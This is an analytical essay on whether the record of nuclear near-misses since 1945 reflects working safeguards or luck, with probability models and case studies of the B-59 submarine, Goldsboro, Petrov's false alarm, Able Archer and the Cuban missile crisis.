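# Whether past near-misses with catastrophic technologies show safety or reliance on luck

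## Two readings of a record without nuclear war

A near-miss is an incident that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but there have been many near-misses. Warning systems gave false alarms of attack, bombers crashed with hydrogen bombs aboard, and leaders in several crises threatened nuclear strikes or planned for them. People disagree about why none of these incidents led to nuclear war, and about what to expect next.

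On the safety reading, a record of near-misses without catastrophe shows that safeguards, caution or learning work. On the luck reading, the same record owes much to factors nobody controlled, so it gives little assurance for the future. Both arguments also appear in debates about other dangerous technologies, including pathogens and advanced AI, but most of the evidence and disagreement concerns the nuclear record.

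### The incident lists

The number of near-misses depends on who counts them. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents from 1945 to early 2018 that might have turned into nuclear war, defined as an attack by one state on another with nuclear weapons. One of the 60 is the Second World War, which did become a nuclear war, so the list holds at most 59 near-misses. Wars and political crises, including the Second World War, make up 34 of the entries. Another 15 are false alarms, meaning warnings of attack when no attack is under way. The remaining 11 are three accidents with weapons, six attempts by terrorist groups or their helpers to obtain a bomb or the material for one, a foiled uranium theft, and the 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, when control of the Soviet arsenal was in flux.

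In *Too Close for Comfort*, published by Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) give a much shorter list of 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002. They include only cases in which somebody contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgment or misperception. This excludes weapons accidents and the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they interpret the evidence as showing that both sides escalated as deliberate strategic hedging rather than by mistake.

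*Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet for the general public, is shorter still. It comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. It describes five incidents, only two of which are among the 13 in the Chatham House table. Two others are accidents: a bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a missile that exploded in its silo in Arkansas in 1980. In the fifth, from 2007, a US Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country. The 2007 incident is also missing from the list of 60.

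The lists differ first of all because their compilers were looking for different things. They also divide events differently, so the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fills five entries in one list and three in the other. The threshold for inclusion also varies a great deal. Baum and colleagues include two events that brought nobody close to nuclear war: a study of nuclear options against the Iraqi army that the US defense secretary ordered in 1990, by his own account out of curiosity, and an attempt by the Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist.

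Secrecy can also make the count too low. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea, and they warn that there may be more cases than the ones they found. Every list includes many American incidents, partly because the United States releases more documents than other nuclear powers. A count of 60 is therefore too high as a measure of how often war was near, but quite possibly too low as a tally of everything that went wrong.

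Baum and colleagues do not rate how close each incident on their list came to nuclear war, because experts disagree. The Chatham House team thinks many came quite close, while the French strategist Bruno Tertrais has argued that none since 1945 did.

### Deterrence, and war by mistake

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the other side expect retaliation whose harm would outweigh any gain from the attack. If it works, it does so by influencing a leader who is deciding whether to start a war, and it requires that some of the defender's weapons survive a first strike.

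Launch on warning is one way to meet that requirement. A state that practises it fires its missiles when its sensors report an incoming attack, before the enemy warheads can destroy them on the ground. This leaves leaders little time to decide. When Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile in 1995, President Boris Yeltsin had ten minutes to decide whether to fire back, according to NTI.

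Together the two practices create a second way for war to start. A government that believes a false alarm may launch what it thinks is retaliation but is in fact the first strike. Deterrence offers little protection in this case, because the leaders think the attack they hoped to deter has already begun. Baum and colleagues sort the possible routes to nuclear war into 14 scenarios, and 11 of them involve a mistake, either unintended escalation or belief in an attack that has not happened. This count does not show which routes are most likely. They also point out that high alert, which is supposed to strengthen deterrence, makes an accidental launch more probable.

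A safeguard is any device, rule or human check that can stop an incident from becoming a catastrophe, for example by keeping a false alarm from leading to a launch. In the American procedure, an alarm automatically starts a first conference. That conference can refer the matter to a threat assessment conference, which can refer it to a missile attack conference that includes a briefing to the president. On 9 November 1979, a technician at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, loaded a training tape into a live computer, and the screens showed a major Soviet strike. Missile crews went on high alert and bomber crews prepared to take off. The officers in the threat assessment conference compared the report with radar and satellite data, which showed no sign of an attack, and closed the matter after six minutes.

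### The outcome of a risk and its size

A man drives home drunk and arrives unharmed. The size of the risk he took depends on how likely a crash was when he set off and how bad it would have been, not on whether he arrived safely. A sober driver would have arrived too, so neighbours who see the car in the driveway the next morning learn very little about whether he drove drunk.

Near-misses tell historians more than the absence of nuclear war alone, because historians can examine why each one did not end in war. Their position is like that of a passenger who has seen a car drift over the centre line twice without crashing. Either the driver noticed and steered back, which means some safeguard was working, however badly, or the road just happened to be empty. The two readings disagree largely about which kind of explanation fits the nuclear near-misses.

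Two probabilities make the distinction precise. The annual risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, and the escalation probability is the probability that an incident ends in catastrophe. When the numbers are small, the annual risk is roughly the number of incidents per year multiplied by the escalation probability. Baum and colleagues build their model by adding two such products, one for threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike and one for false beliefs of being under attack. They put no figures in the model because, at this stage, the figures would be mostly guesswork.

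The annual risk depends heavily on the second factor, the probability that an incident escalates to nuclear war. Their 59 incidents over about 72 years come to roughly 0.8 a year. If, purely for illustration, one such incident in 1,000 would end in nuclear war, the annual risk is about 1 in 1,200. If it is one in 50, the annual risk is about 1 in 60, which few people would accept from any other technology. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is compatible with both, since even at one in 50, the chance of getting through all 59 incidents without one is about 30 per cent. Counting incidents, however carefully, does not yield the escalation probability, and estimating it requires looking at what stopped them.

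### The two arguments

The safety reading, as a short argument, runs like this:

1. Since 1945 nuclear-armed states have gone through dozens of incidents that could have led to nuclear war, and none of them did.
2. What stopped these incidents was, for the most part, safeguards and caution: leaders who feared retaliation, officers who checked a warning against other data, devices that kept a damaged bomb from exploding.
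3. Safeguards and caution of this kind are still in place, and experience has improved some of them.
4. Therefore the escalation probability of the next incident is low, and the record is good evidence that it is.

The luck reading starts from the same place:

1. Since 1945 nuclear-armed states have gone through dozens of incidents that could have led to nuclear war, and none of them did.
2. What stopped at least some of the most dangerous ones was factors nobody controlled, such as which officer was on duty, or whether a false alarm came in a calm week or a tense one.
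3. Nothing ensures that such factors will turn out well the next time.
4. Therefore the record gives little assurance about the next incident, and if incidents keep coming, one of them will probably end in nuclear war.

The arguments differ in their second premise, which is a claim about causes and has to be settled, as far as it can be, by examining each incident.

The two readings carry different burdens of proof. A defender of the safety reading must show that safeguards made escalation unlikely in nearly all of the incidents, because a few with a high probability of escalation would be enough on their own to make the annual risk large. A defender of the luck reading needs only those few, but must show that they were that dangerous. Evidence that one check failed or one officer hesitated is not enough if a later safeguard would probably have caught the mistake.

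Much of the evidence can support either reading. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, mainly because individuals, often acting against protocol, several times prevented the use of nuclear weapons. One can answer that an officer who doubts his instruments is the safeguard one would want in such a post, and that the militaries concerned had put him there. Whether his doubt counts as caution or as luck depends on how likely another officer in the same post was to share it, which we can seldom determine from the documents.

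Recent cases can also be read both ways. In May 2025, nuclear-armed India and Pakistan fought a brief war. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the yearly assessment from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, and that both governments took steps to avoid escalation. Someone who holds the safety reading will stress the efforts to avoid escalation, while someone who holds the luck reading will stress the attacks on those bases.

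### Nuclear risk in late 2026

Both arguments use the past to predict the future, so it matters how closely today's nuclear arrangements resemble those that produced the record. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. SIPRI estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high operational alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China and India, which used to keep warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, may now occasionally deploy a small number together.

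The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the usable stockpile about 130 warheads above the previous year's estimate. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years too, as dismantling slows and new deployments speed up. China, with around 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

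The treaties have fared worse. New START, the last agreement that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), its end left the two largest arsenals without binding caps for the first time in more than half a century. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended their review conference without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

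When New START expired, Washington and Moscow agreed to reopen a high-level military channel that they had suspended in 2021, and the Kremlin said that both sides wanted arms talks soon. Ten months later those talks had not begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen, reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on arms reductions, which China has consistently refused to join, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

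## What counts as a near-miss

Calling an incident a near-miss means claiming that it could have led to a catastrophe. That covers a wide range of incidents, from a bomber crash in which a single switch prevented disaster to a staff exercise that worried a foreign government. People usually judge how close an incident came by how many further failures the catastrophe needed, how probable those failures were at the time, or how close the participants believed they were. These measures can give quite different results for the same incident.

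### Three measures of closeness

Investigators can often count from wreckage or logs how many more failures would have caused a catastrophe, but this count can mislead because failures are not equally likely. If three of the four devices that prevent a bomb from exploding accidentally have failed, the bomb is one failure away from exploding. But a bomb whose one remaining switch fails in 1 accident out of 100,000 is safer than a bomb with two remaining switches that each fail in 1 out of 100, because the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, assuming they fail independently. If one electrical fault would defeat both, the chance is closer to 1 in 100.

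The probability of the further failures is the measure that matters for predicting the next incident, since it is simply the escalation probability of this one. For incidents that turn on somebody's decision, Baum and colleagues offer a model that makes it fairly exact. A state, or a person in it who is able to launch, has at any moment some inclination to use nuclear weapons and some threshold that the inclination must reach before a launch follows. International tension and false alarms raise the inclination. A strong norm against nuclear use raises the threshold, and small, low-yield weapons may lower it. Nobody can observe either quantity, so the model treats each as a probability distribution, and the probability of a launch is

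P(launch) = P(inclination ≥ threshold).

Baum and colleagues do not specify the shape of the distributions. If both are independent bell curves, the probability of a launch depends on the gap between their averages divided by their combined spread (the square root of the sum of the two variances). In an invented case with an average threshold of 10 units, an average inclination of 4 and a combined spread of 2.5, the gap is 2.4 spreads and the probability is about 0.8 per cent. If a crisis raises the average inclination to 7, halving the gap, the probability rises to about 11.5 per cent. Doubling the spread without changing the averages has the same effect. A leader whose state of mind is hard to read may therefore deserve a higher estimate than one known to be calm, even if the best guess about both is the same.

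The model depends on someone's inclinations, so it does not cover accidents such as a bomb falling out of an aircraft. For accidents, one instead multiplies the chance that the first remaining safety device fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Both methods also require choosing a moment at which to estimate the probability, because it changes as the incident unfolds and always looks highest just before the danger passes.

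The third measure, what the participants believed, is the easiest to find in memoirs and the least reliable. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, a forum post about global risks, lists several definitions that resemble these three and objects to this one because participants can overestimate a small danger or overlook a real one. Belief is still worth recording when the believer controls a weapon, because a commander who thinks war has begun is more inclined to fire, even if he is wrong.

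### The submarine B-59, October 1962

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to make it surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine had a nuclear torpedo. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, put the torpedo's yield at about 15 kilotons, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans had told Moscow that four or five harmless explosions would be the signal to surface, but the submarine commanders say the message never reached them, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

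Accounts of what followed differ in ways that affect how close it was. The most famous comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the signals-intelligence team on board, and was published by the Russian researcher Alexander Mozgovoi in 2002. In the National Security Archive's translation, *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, the crisis takes place under water. The temperature in the compartments was 45 to 50 degrees, carbon dioxide had built up, and officers on duty were fainting one after another. After about four hours, there was an explosion heavier than the others. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready, shouting that they would die but sink the Americans. He then controlled his anger, consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the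 political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov does not describe a vote or a veto.

The National Security Archive (2022) gives a second version, from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. In his account, B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries when American aircraft flew over, shining searchlights and firing guns. Savitsky thought the war had started and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, so the order never reached the torpedo officer.

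Arkhipov is the only man on the tower who left a public account. In his 1997 Moscow talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described the searchlights, twelve overflights and more than 300 cannon shells, but never mentioned a nuclear order or any role he played in stopping one. He said the commander might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive after the first burst of fire, and once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or past it. "That is war," he said. He was also complaining that the press had set out to defame the Soviet navy, so his silence about the torpedo is weak evidence either way.

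Mozgovoi's account and that of Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive, are closer than writers often suggest. In Savranskaya's 2007 work, cited by Baum and colleagues, the communications officer of B-59 says that Arkhipov did calm the captain, that an accident was possible, and that the crew never came close to firing on purpose. This officer is very probably Orlov, the source of Mozgovoi's dramatic scene. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, Savranskaya (2005) concluded that bad communications and failing equipment might have led the commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. Both writers describe a furious captain and a colleague who calmed him. The remaining dispute is over whether the captain ever intended to fire. According to Burr and Blanton, the other commanders do not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order.

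Even if he did give the order to prepare the torpedo, that was not an order to fire it. On another of the four submarines, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov had his nuclear torpedo prepared in order to impress his political officer, then told his subordinates he had no intention of using it "because we would go up with it if we did."

Several safeguards could still have prevented an explosion after Savitsky spoke. One officer slept beside the torpedo, and The Maritime Executive reports that he alone carried the keys for loading it and that the weapon was not fully ready for combat. The rules were a less clear safeguard. Ketov recalled that a vice-admiral had told the captains to use the weapon if the Americans holed the hull, either below or above water, or if Moscow gave the order. None of these conditions applied to B-59. But by the same account, the vice-admiral also advised the captains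 to use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards. On B-130, the officer who guarded the torpedo insisted that he needed permission from headquarters to arm it.

On the more alarming reading, Savitsky's inclination to launch crossed his threshold in the model and Arkhipov's did not, so the submarine stayed below the threshold for a launch. How much that tells us depends on how the officers influenced each other. Suppose that a launch needed the consent of three officers and that each had an even chance of giving it. If they judged separately, the chance of a launch was one in eight; if the other two would have followed the captain, it was one in two. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, a chapter on how to study nuclear risk from past incidents, asks whether one dissenter among three means that the odds were one in three, or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments.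 Nobody knows, because one evening's outcome cannot show how the same men would have behaved on other evenings.

Measuring a near-miss by what the participants believed gives different results for the two sides here. Savitsky may have thought he was already at war, while the Americans above him thought they were sending a signal.

### The Goldsboro crash, January 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber lost a wing and dropped two hydrogen bombs near Goldsboro, North Carolina. One came down largely intact, but the other's parachute failed and it broke apart on impact. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later said that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion by "literally the failure of two wires to cross".

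Accounts differ on how many safety devices failed in this accident, even though no decision was involved. Baum and colleagues repeat the common figure that five of the six devices on the intact bomb failed. Parker Jones, who supervised work on weapons safety at Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear bombs, corrected that figure in a 1969 memo that became public in 2013. He counted four devices, of which three had given no protection in this accident. Only a simple low-voltage switch remained, which the crew had left on "safe". Although "five of six" sounds much worse than "three of four", both counts leave one device, so they agree on the first measure.

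Jones then asked the more useful question of how likely the last switch was to fail. He thought it credible that an aircraft breaking up could cause a short circuit that bypassed the switch, and he concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough to fly on airborne alert. His memo supports the view that the risk was too high for that purpose, but he gave no probability, and his conclusion is as compatible with a 1 in 10 chance of failure as with 1 in 1,000.

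The other bomb further complicates any count of switches. The recovery team dug out its switch and found it showing "arm". Later technical analysis at Sandia, which researchers obtained and published in 2014, attributed this to the impact. The shock had turned the indicator to "arm" but had also broken the contacts needed for a detonation. Because the bomb fell without its parachute, the timer that should have started the high-voltage battery had not finished running. The switch that seemed to have failed had therefore been in the safe position during the fall, and the bomb ended up harmless partly because of damage that no engineer had designed as a safeguard.

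The count for Goldsboro refers to a nuclear explosion in North Carolina, which would have been horrific but would not by itself have been a nuclear war. A war would also have required the American government to mistake the explosion for a Soviet attack and strike back. Bennett counts 36 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons, none of which set off a nuclear explosion, and thinks the one that carried the greatest risk of war may have been a 1968 crash near the air base at Thule in Greenland. An early-warning radar stood there, so although the bomb at Goldsboro may well have been closer to detonating, a nuclear explosion at Thule could more easily have been mistaken for the start of an attack.

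### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile on its way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, later said that it reported four more after the first. He judged the alarm false. Baum and colleagues write that he declined to report it to his superiors, but in other versions he phoned them to report a malfunction. The satellite had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

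Petrov had no power to start a nuclear war, though popular accounts say he chose not to start one. His job was to assess the warning and report his assessment to his superiors, and people several levels above him would decide whether to fire. The model is helpful here because it includes only the inclinations of people with the authority and the means to launch. Petrov could affect those inclinations only by what he told his superiors.

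How close the incident came to war therefore depends mostly on people who never had to act. For war to follow, another officer in Petrov's place would have had to report the warning as real. The General Staff and the political leadership would have had to believe it, even though ground radars would have shown nothing when the supposed missiles should have come into range. The leaders would then have had to order a launch. Suppose, for illustration, that another officer would have passed the warning on half the time, that his superiors would have believed it one time in five, and that leaders who believed it would have fired one time in ten. The chance of war would then have been 1 per cent, and Petrov's judgement affects only the first of these three probabilities.

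The dispute is about the second and third. When an American group honoured Petrov in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither superpower could have decided on a launch, or even considered one, on data from a single system. The Russian government was vouching for its own safeguards, but the requirement it described is plausible. Bruce Blair, a former US missile officer who became a leading student of nuclear command, disagreed. He thought the Soviet system in 1983 expected an attack and was set to retaliate quickly, and that leaders with only minutes to decide would have done so. The tension was real, since Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before Petrov's false alarm. But neither side can cite a case that autumn in which the leadership received such a warning and had to choose whether to launch.

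The alarm was at least three steps from war by the count of failures. Petrov later said that he had not been certain it was false, so for some minutes he believed that missiles might be coming. His uncertainty is good evidence that another officer might have reported an attack, but we can learn little from it about what his superiors would have done with the report.

### Able Archer, November 1983

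Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise in western Europe that simulated the move to nuclear war. Soviet intelligence watched it to find out whether it was cover for a real attack. Baum and colleagues report that the Soviet Union moved leaders to a bunker and put nuclear bombers on runway alert, and they think it is still unclear how close the country came to striking.

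Two assessments of Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, disagree about how dangerous it was. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers to the White House, completed a secret review, which the government released in 2015. The board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger, and it criticised American intelligence for playing down the Soviet fear. It credited Leonard Perroots, an air force intelligence chief in Europe, who saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American one in response. The board judged that he had acted on instinct, without the information he needed. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Drawing mainly on Soviet-bloc records, Miles argues that Soviet officials followed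 the exercise closely, as they followed others, but that the leadership did not expect an attack and was not preparing to strike first.

Unlike in the other three cases, no device failed and no alarm sounded during Able Archer, so whether it counts as a near-miss depends on how inclined Soviet leaders were to strike. The evidence about that is ambiguous. Bombers on runway alert could mean that the leaders were considering a first strike, or that a cautious military wanted its aircraft to survive an attack.

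Belief is no simpler, because an intelligence officer abroad who collected signs of war, a general in East Germany and a member of the Politburo may all have had different fears. Only the Politburo could have started a war. Western leaders at the time had little idea that the Soviet side was worried. Bennett takes the case as proof that the real risks were much higher than leaders understood, but that conclusion holds only if the leadership in Moscow was frightened, which Miles disputes. The board's phrase "hair trigger" looks too strong on the published evidence, although a worried military on alert is still more dangerous than a calm one, and it would have been more dangerous still if the Americans had raised their own alert in response.

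### Missing incidents and inflated ones

These four incidents are well known, but any list of near-misses has systematic gaps. Bennett notes that governments have very strong incentives to hide nuclear near-misses, and that some operators never learn that they nearly caused an accident. Outsiders know about the Soviet cases largely from American intelligence and participants' post-1991 memoirs. They know least about the other seven nuclear states, yet several of these have weaker warning systems and would have less time to decide. Research is slow even in the American archives, which are the most open. Scott Sagan, the political scientist who uncovered many of the incidents now on the standard lists for *The Limits of Safety* (1993), thought he had probably found only a small fraction of the total.

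The B-59 incident shows that a near-miss can stay out of the record for decades. In December 1962, the submarine commanders drafted a report on the voyage for their superiors in Moscow. It mentions a torpedo attack on another of the boats but no incident on B-59. According to the National Security Archive, the commanders kept the story quiet for almost 40 years. A journalist reported it in 1995, and a conference in Havana made it widely known in 2002. Someone listing the missile crisis's near-misses in 1990, even with access to every American document, would have left out the one that many now call the most dangerous.

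Secrecy can also create a false trend. American accidents with nuclear weapons seem to have become rarer. The decision to keep fewer bombers on alert could explain this, but Bennett notes that recent accidents may still be classified.

Once a near-miss becomes public, retellings tend to exaggerate it. In October 2002 the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted Thomas Blanton, then director of the National Security Archive: "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world." In the Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Averted*, Savitsky orders his crew to launch the torpedo at an American aircraft carrier, whereas Orlov recalls only an order to make it ready. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) adds that the political officer agreed, that two approvals would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov was on board by coincidence. Orlov mentions only that the captain consulted the two men,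 and he recalls that officers of the brigade headquarters travelled on the submarines, so it was no coincidence that one of them carried someone of Arkhipov's rank. In May 2026 the headline of Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* credited him with the existence of most people now alive. The National Security Archive complains of "sensationalist accounts", though its own director's remark did much to set their tone.

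Politicians also exaggerate near-misses. In 1952 President Truman claimed to have forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum that threatened nuclear force. Historians have found a diplomatic note asking the Soviet Union to leave, but no ultimatum. Reports that a Soviet submarine carried nuclear weapons into the Bay of Bengal during the 1971 Indo-Pakistani war seem to come from a more innocent confusion about the phrase "nuclear submarine", which means that the submarine is nuclear-powered. Baum and colleagues list both episodes and note the doubts about them.

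The evidence for a celebrated case can be thin, as the entry for Okinawa shows. John Bordne, who served in an American missile crew there, recalls that during the missile crisis his superiors sent an order to launch 32 nuclear missiles and withdrew it only when the crew asked about the alert level. His account is disputed, and the order may never have been sent. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* nonetheless marks 28 October as a day of commemoration for Bordne and his commander, right after Arkhipov's. Disarmament campaigners have good reason to tell such stories, and a story about one hero and one decision is easier to tell than one about keys, stairways and ground radars.

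The two distortions affect different quantities, so they do not cancel out, and correcting one does not correct the other. Secrecy lowers the number of incidents that anyone can count, while exaggeration raises the probability of escalation that people assign to the incidents they know about. A list of near-misses can be much too short and still lead readers to overestimate the danger of each incident on it.

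### What a judgement of closeness has to state

To defend a judgement about whether an event was a near-miss, an analyst has to specify the catastrophe, since a nuclear war usually requires more to go wrong than a single nuclear explosion does. The analyst also has to state the moment from which they are measuring how close the catastrophe was. They should list the safeguards that remained and say whether a single cause could have defeated several of them. They should then give a rough range for the probability that all the safeguards would have failed, and explain why they chose it. They should also identify the witnesses and say what each could see, when each first told the story, and what each stood to gain by telling it that way.

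On 27 October 1962 the exhausted captain of the submarine B-59, cut off from Moscow and unsure whether war had begun, probably called for his nuclear torpedo. For it to explode, the torpedo officer then had to receive the order and carry it out, the captain had to stay angry long enough to order it fired, and Arkhipov had to give way or lose the argument. These steps were not independent, because another explosion or burst of gunfire could have pushed all three men the same way. The evidence comes from a man who was on board but not on the tower, from the commander of a different submarine, and from Arkhipov, who avoided the subject. A chance of one in 20 is defensible, and so is one in several hundred, but one in three is more than this evidence supports. Burr and Blanton expect that the Americans would have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons of their own, and American carriers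 had nuclear depth charges on board. The evidence from the submarine cannot show whether the exchange would have stopped at sea.

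## What it means to say that luck prevented a catastrophe

People who say that luck prevented a nuclear war in October 1962 may mean any of three things: that the good outcome was improbable; that it depended on something nobody controlled, such as cloud cover or the temper of the man on duty; or that it was fragile, so a small change in circumstances would have brought war. Each claim needs different evidence, and only the first is directly about the probability of escalation.

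### Improbable, uncontrolled, fragile

Philosophers explain luck in at least three ways. For Nicholas Rescher, a lucky event is a welcome one that was unlikely to happen. The lack-of-control account, which owes much to Thomas Nagel's 1976 essay *Moral Luck*, counts an event as lucky for a person if it matters to them and they do not control it. On Duncan Pritchard's modal account, an event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in many of the possible worlds that differ only slightly from it. A lottery win is lucky in this sense because the ticket would have lost if the balls had bounced a little differently.

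Defining luck as lack of control or as fragility runs into counterexamples. People don't think it lucky that the sun rose this morning, even though they have no control over it. Against the modal account, which defines luck as fragility, Jennifer Lackey describes a woman who buries a treasure in the one spot on an island where roses will grow. A man who doesn't know about the treasure but is set on planting roses digs there and finds it. He was surely lucky, even though no small change in circumstances would have stopped him from finding it.

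An outcome can be fragile without being improbable, and anyone trying to predict the next crisis should avoid confusing the two. A driver on a two-lane road passes within a couple of metres of a head-on collision every time a car comes the other way. A slight turn of the other driver's wheel would be fatal, and she has no control over it. But other drivers almost never make that turn, so her safe arrival is likely even though it is fragile and outside her control. To conclude that war was likely because a small change would have caused it, one has to say how likely that change was.

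Even when the estimated risk is very alarming, the good outcome may not be improbable. Hellman, an engineer who wants to apply nuclear-reactor risk analysis to deterrence, cites Kennedy's later estimate that the odds of war had been between one in three and even. If Kennedy was right, peace was at least as likely as war. People who call that outcome lucky usually mean that a one-in-three chance of nuclear war is intolerable. That is true, but it is a judgement about the risk rather than the outcome.

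### Nuclear luck

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, has done much to make luck a subject of nuclear scholarship. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) criticises scholars for leaving out nuclear luck when military and political leaders have long acknowledged it. He offers a definition of nuclear luck as a way to think about the limits of control, and he argues that some of what matters about nuclear war is unknowable. Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, which draws heavily on Pelopidas, describes nuclear luck as the idea that organisational methods and safety procedures do not fully explain why a nuclear strike did not happen. This is a lack-of-control account in which control belongs to the whole apparatus of command rather than to one person.

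Kalanyos goes further and holds that nobody can put a number on luck. He criticises the physician Alan Phillips for trying, and the strategist Thomas Schelling for supposing that even an inadvertent war has a probability. That goes too far. Kalanyos approves of Matthew Rendall's argument that deterrence will one day fail through an accident or miscalculation, which is itself a claim about probability because it requires that the annual risk not shrink towards zero. If no probability applies, not even a wide range, then neither the luck reading nor the safety reading can support a forecast. It is defensible to say that in some cases we can establish that an outcome was beyond anyone's control without knowing how likely it was.

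### What Kennedy and Khrushchev decided

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. After nearly a week of secret talks with his advisers, he announced a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

Much of this was the result of deliberate choices. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended attacking Cuba, and Kennedy refused. Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, urged him to negotiate and to consider trading missile sites. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022) contrasts this advice with Kennedy's later treatment of him. Six of Kennedy's former advisers described the settlement in *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Time, 1982). The United States asked only for the removal of the Soviet nuclear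 capability from Cuba, and publicly promised not to invade if it was removed. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, also told the Soviets privately that American missiles would leave Turkey. The few who knew of this second assurance kept it secret because, according to the Time article, allies would have seen it as a concession made in fear. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, disclosed in 1987 that Kennedy had also prepared a fallback, a public trade of missiles that the United Nations would propose.

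Theodore Voorhees, an American lawyer who wrote a history of the crisis, concludes that there was never much danger of nuclear war. *Nuclear Folly*, a review in The American Scholar of a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, places Voorhees and Plokhy at opposite ends of the debate. Voorhees bases his case on the two leaders, and he is probably right about them. Neither wanted a war, and both gave up something to avoid one. But his argument does not cover the ways a war could have started without a decision by either leader.

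### What they did not control

Three things on or before 27 October lay partly or wholly outside those decisions.

That day the pilot of a U-2 from Alaska, on a routine flight to the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests, lost his way and flew over the Chukotka peninsula in the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, and American fighters carrying air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads took off to protect it. The pilot found his bearings and glided home almost out of fuel. Kennedy had not known that the plane was in the air. Khrushchev complained to him the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber.

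Soviet troops shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Hatfield (2013) explains how in *Luck in war*. General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander on the island, had told his men not to fire without his approval unless the Americans attacked. He was away from his post when the plane appeared. His subordinates had minutes to decide whether an air campaign had begun, and they interpreted the order loosely. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier that American aircraft would bomb the battery responsible if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but Kennedy now held back.

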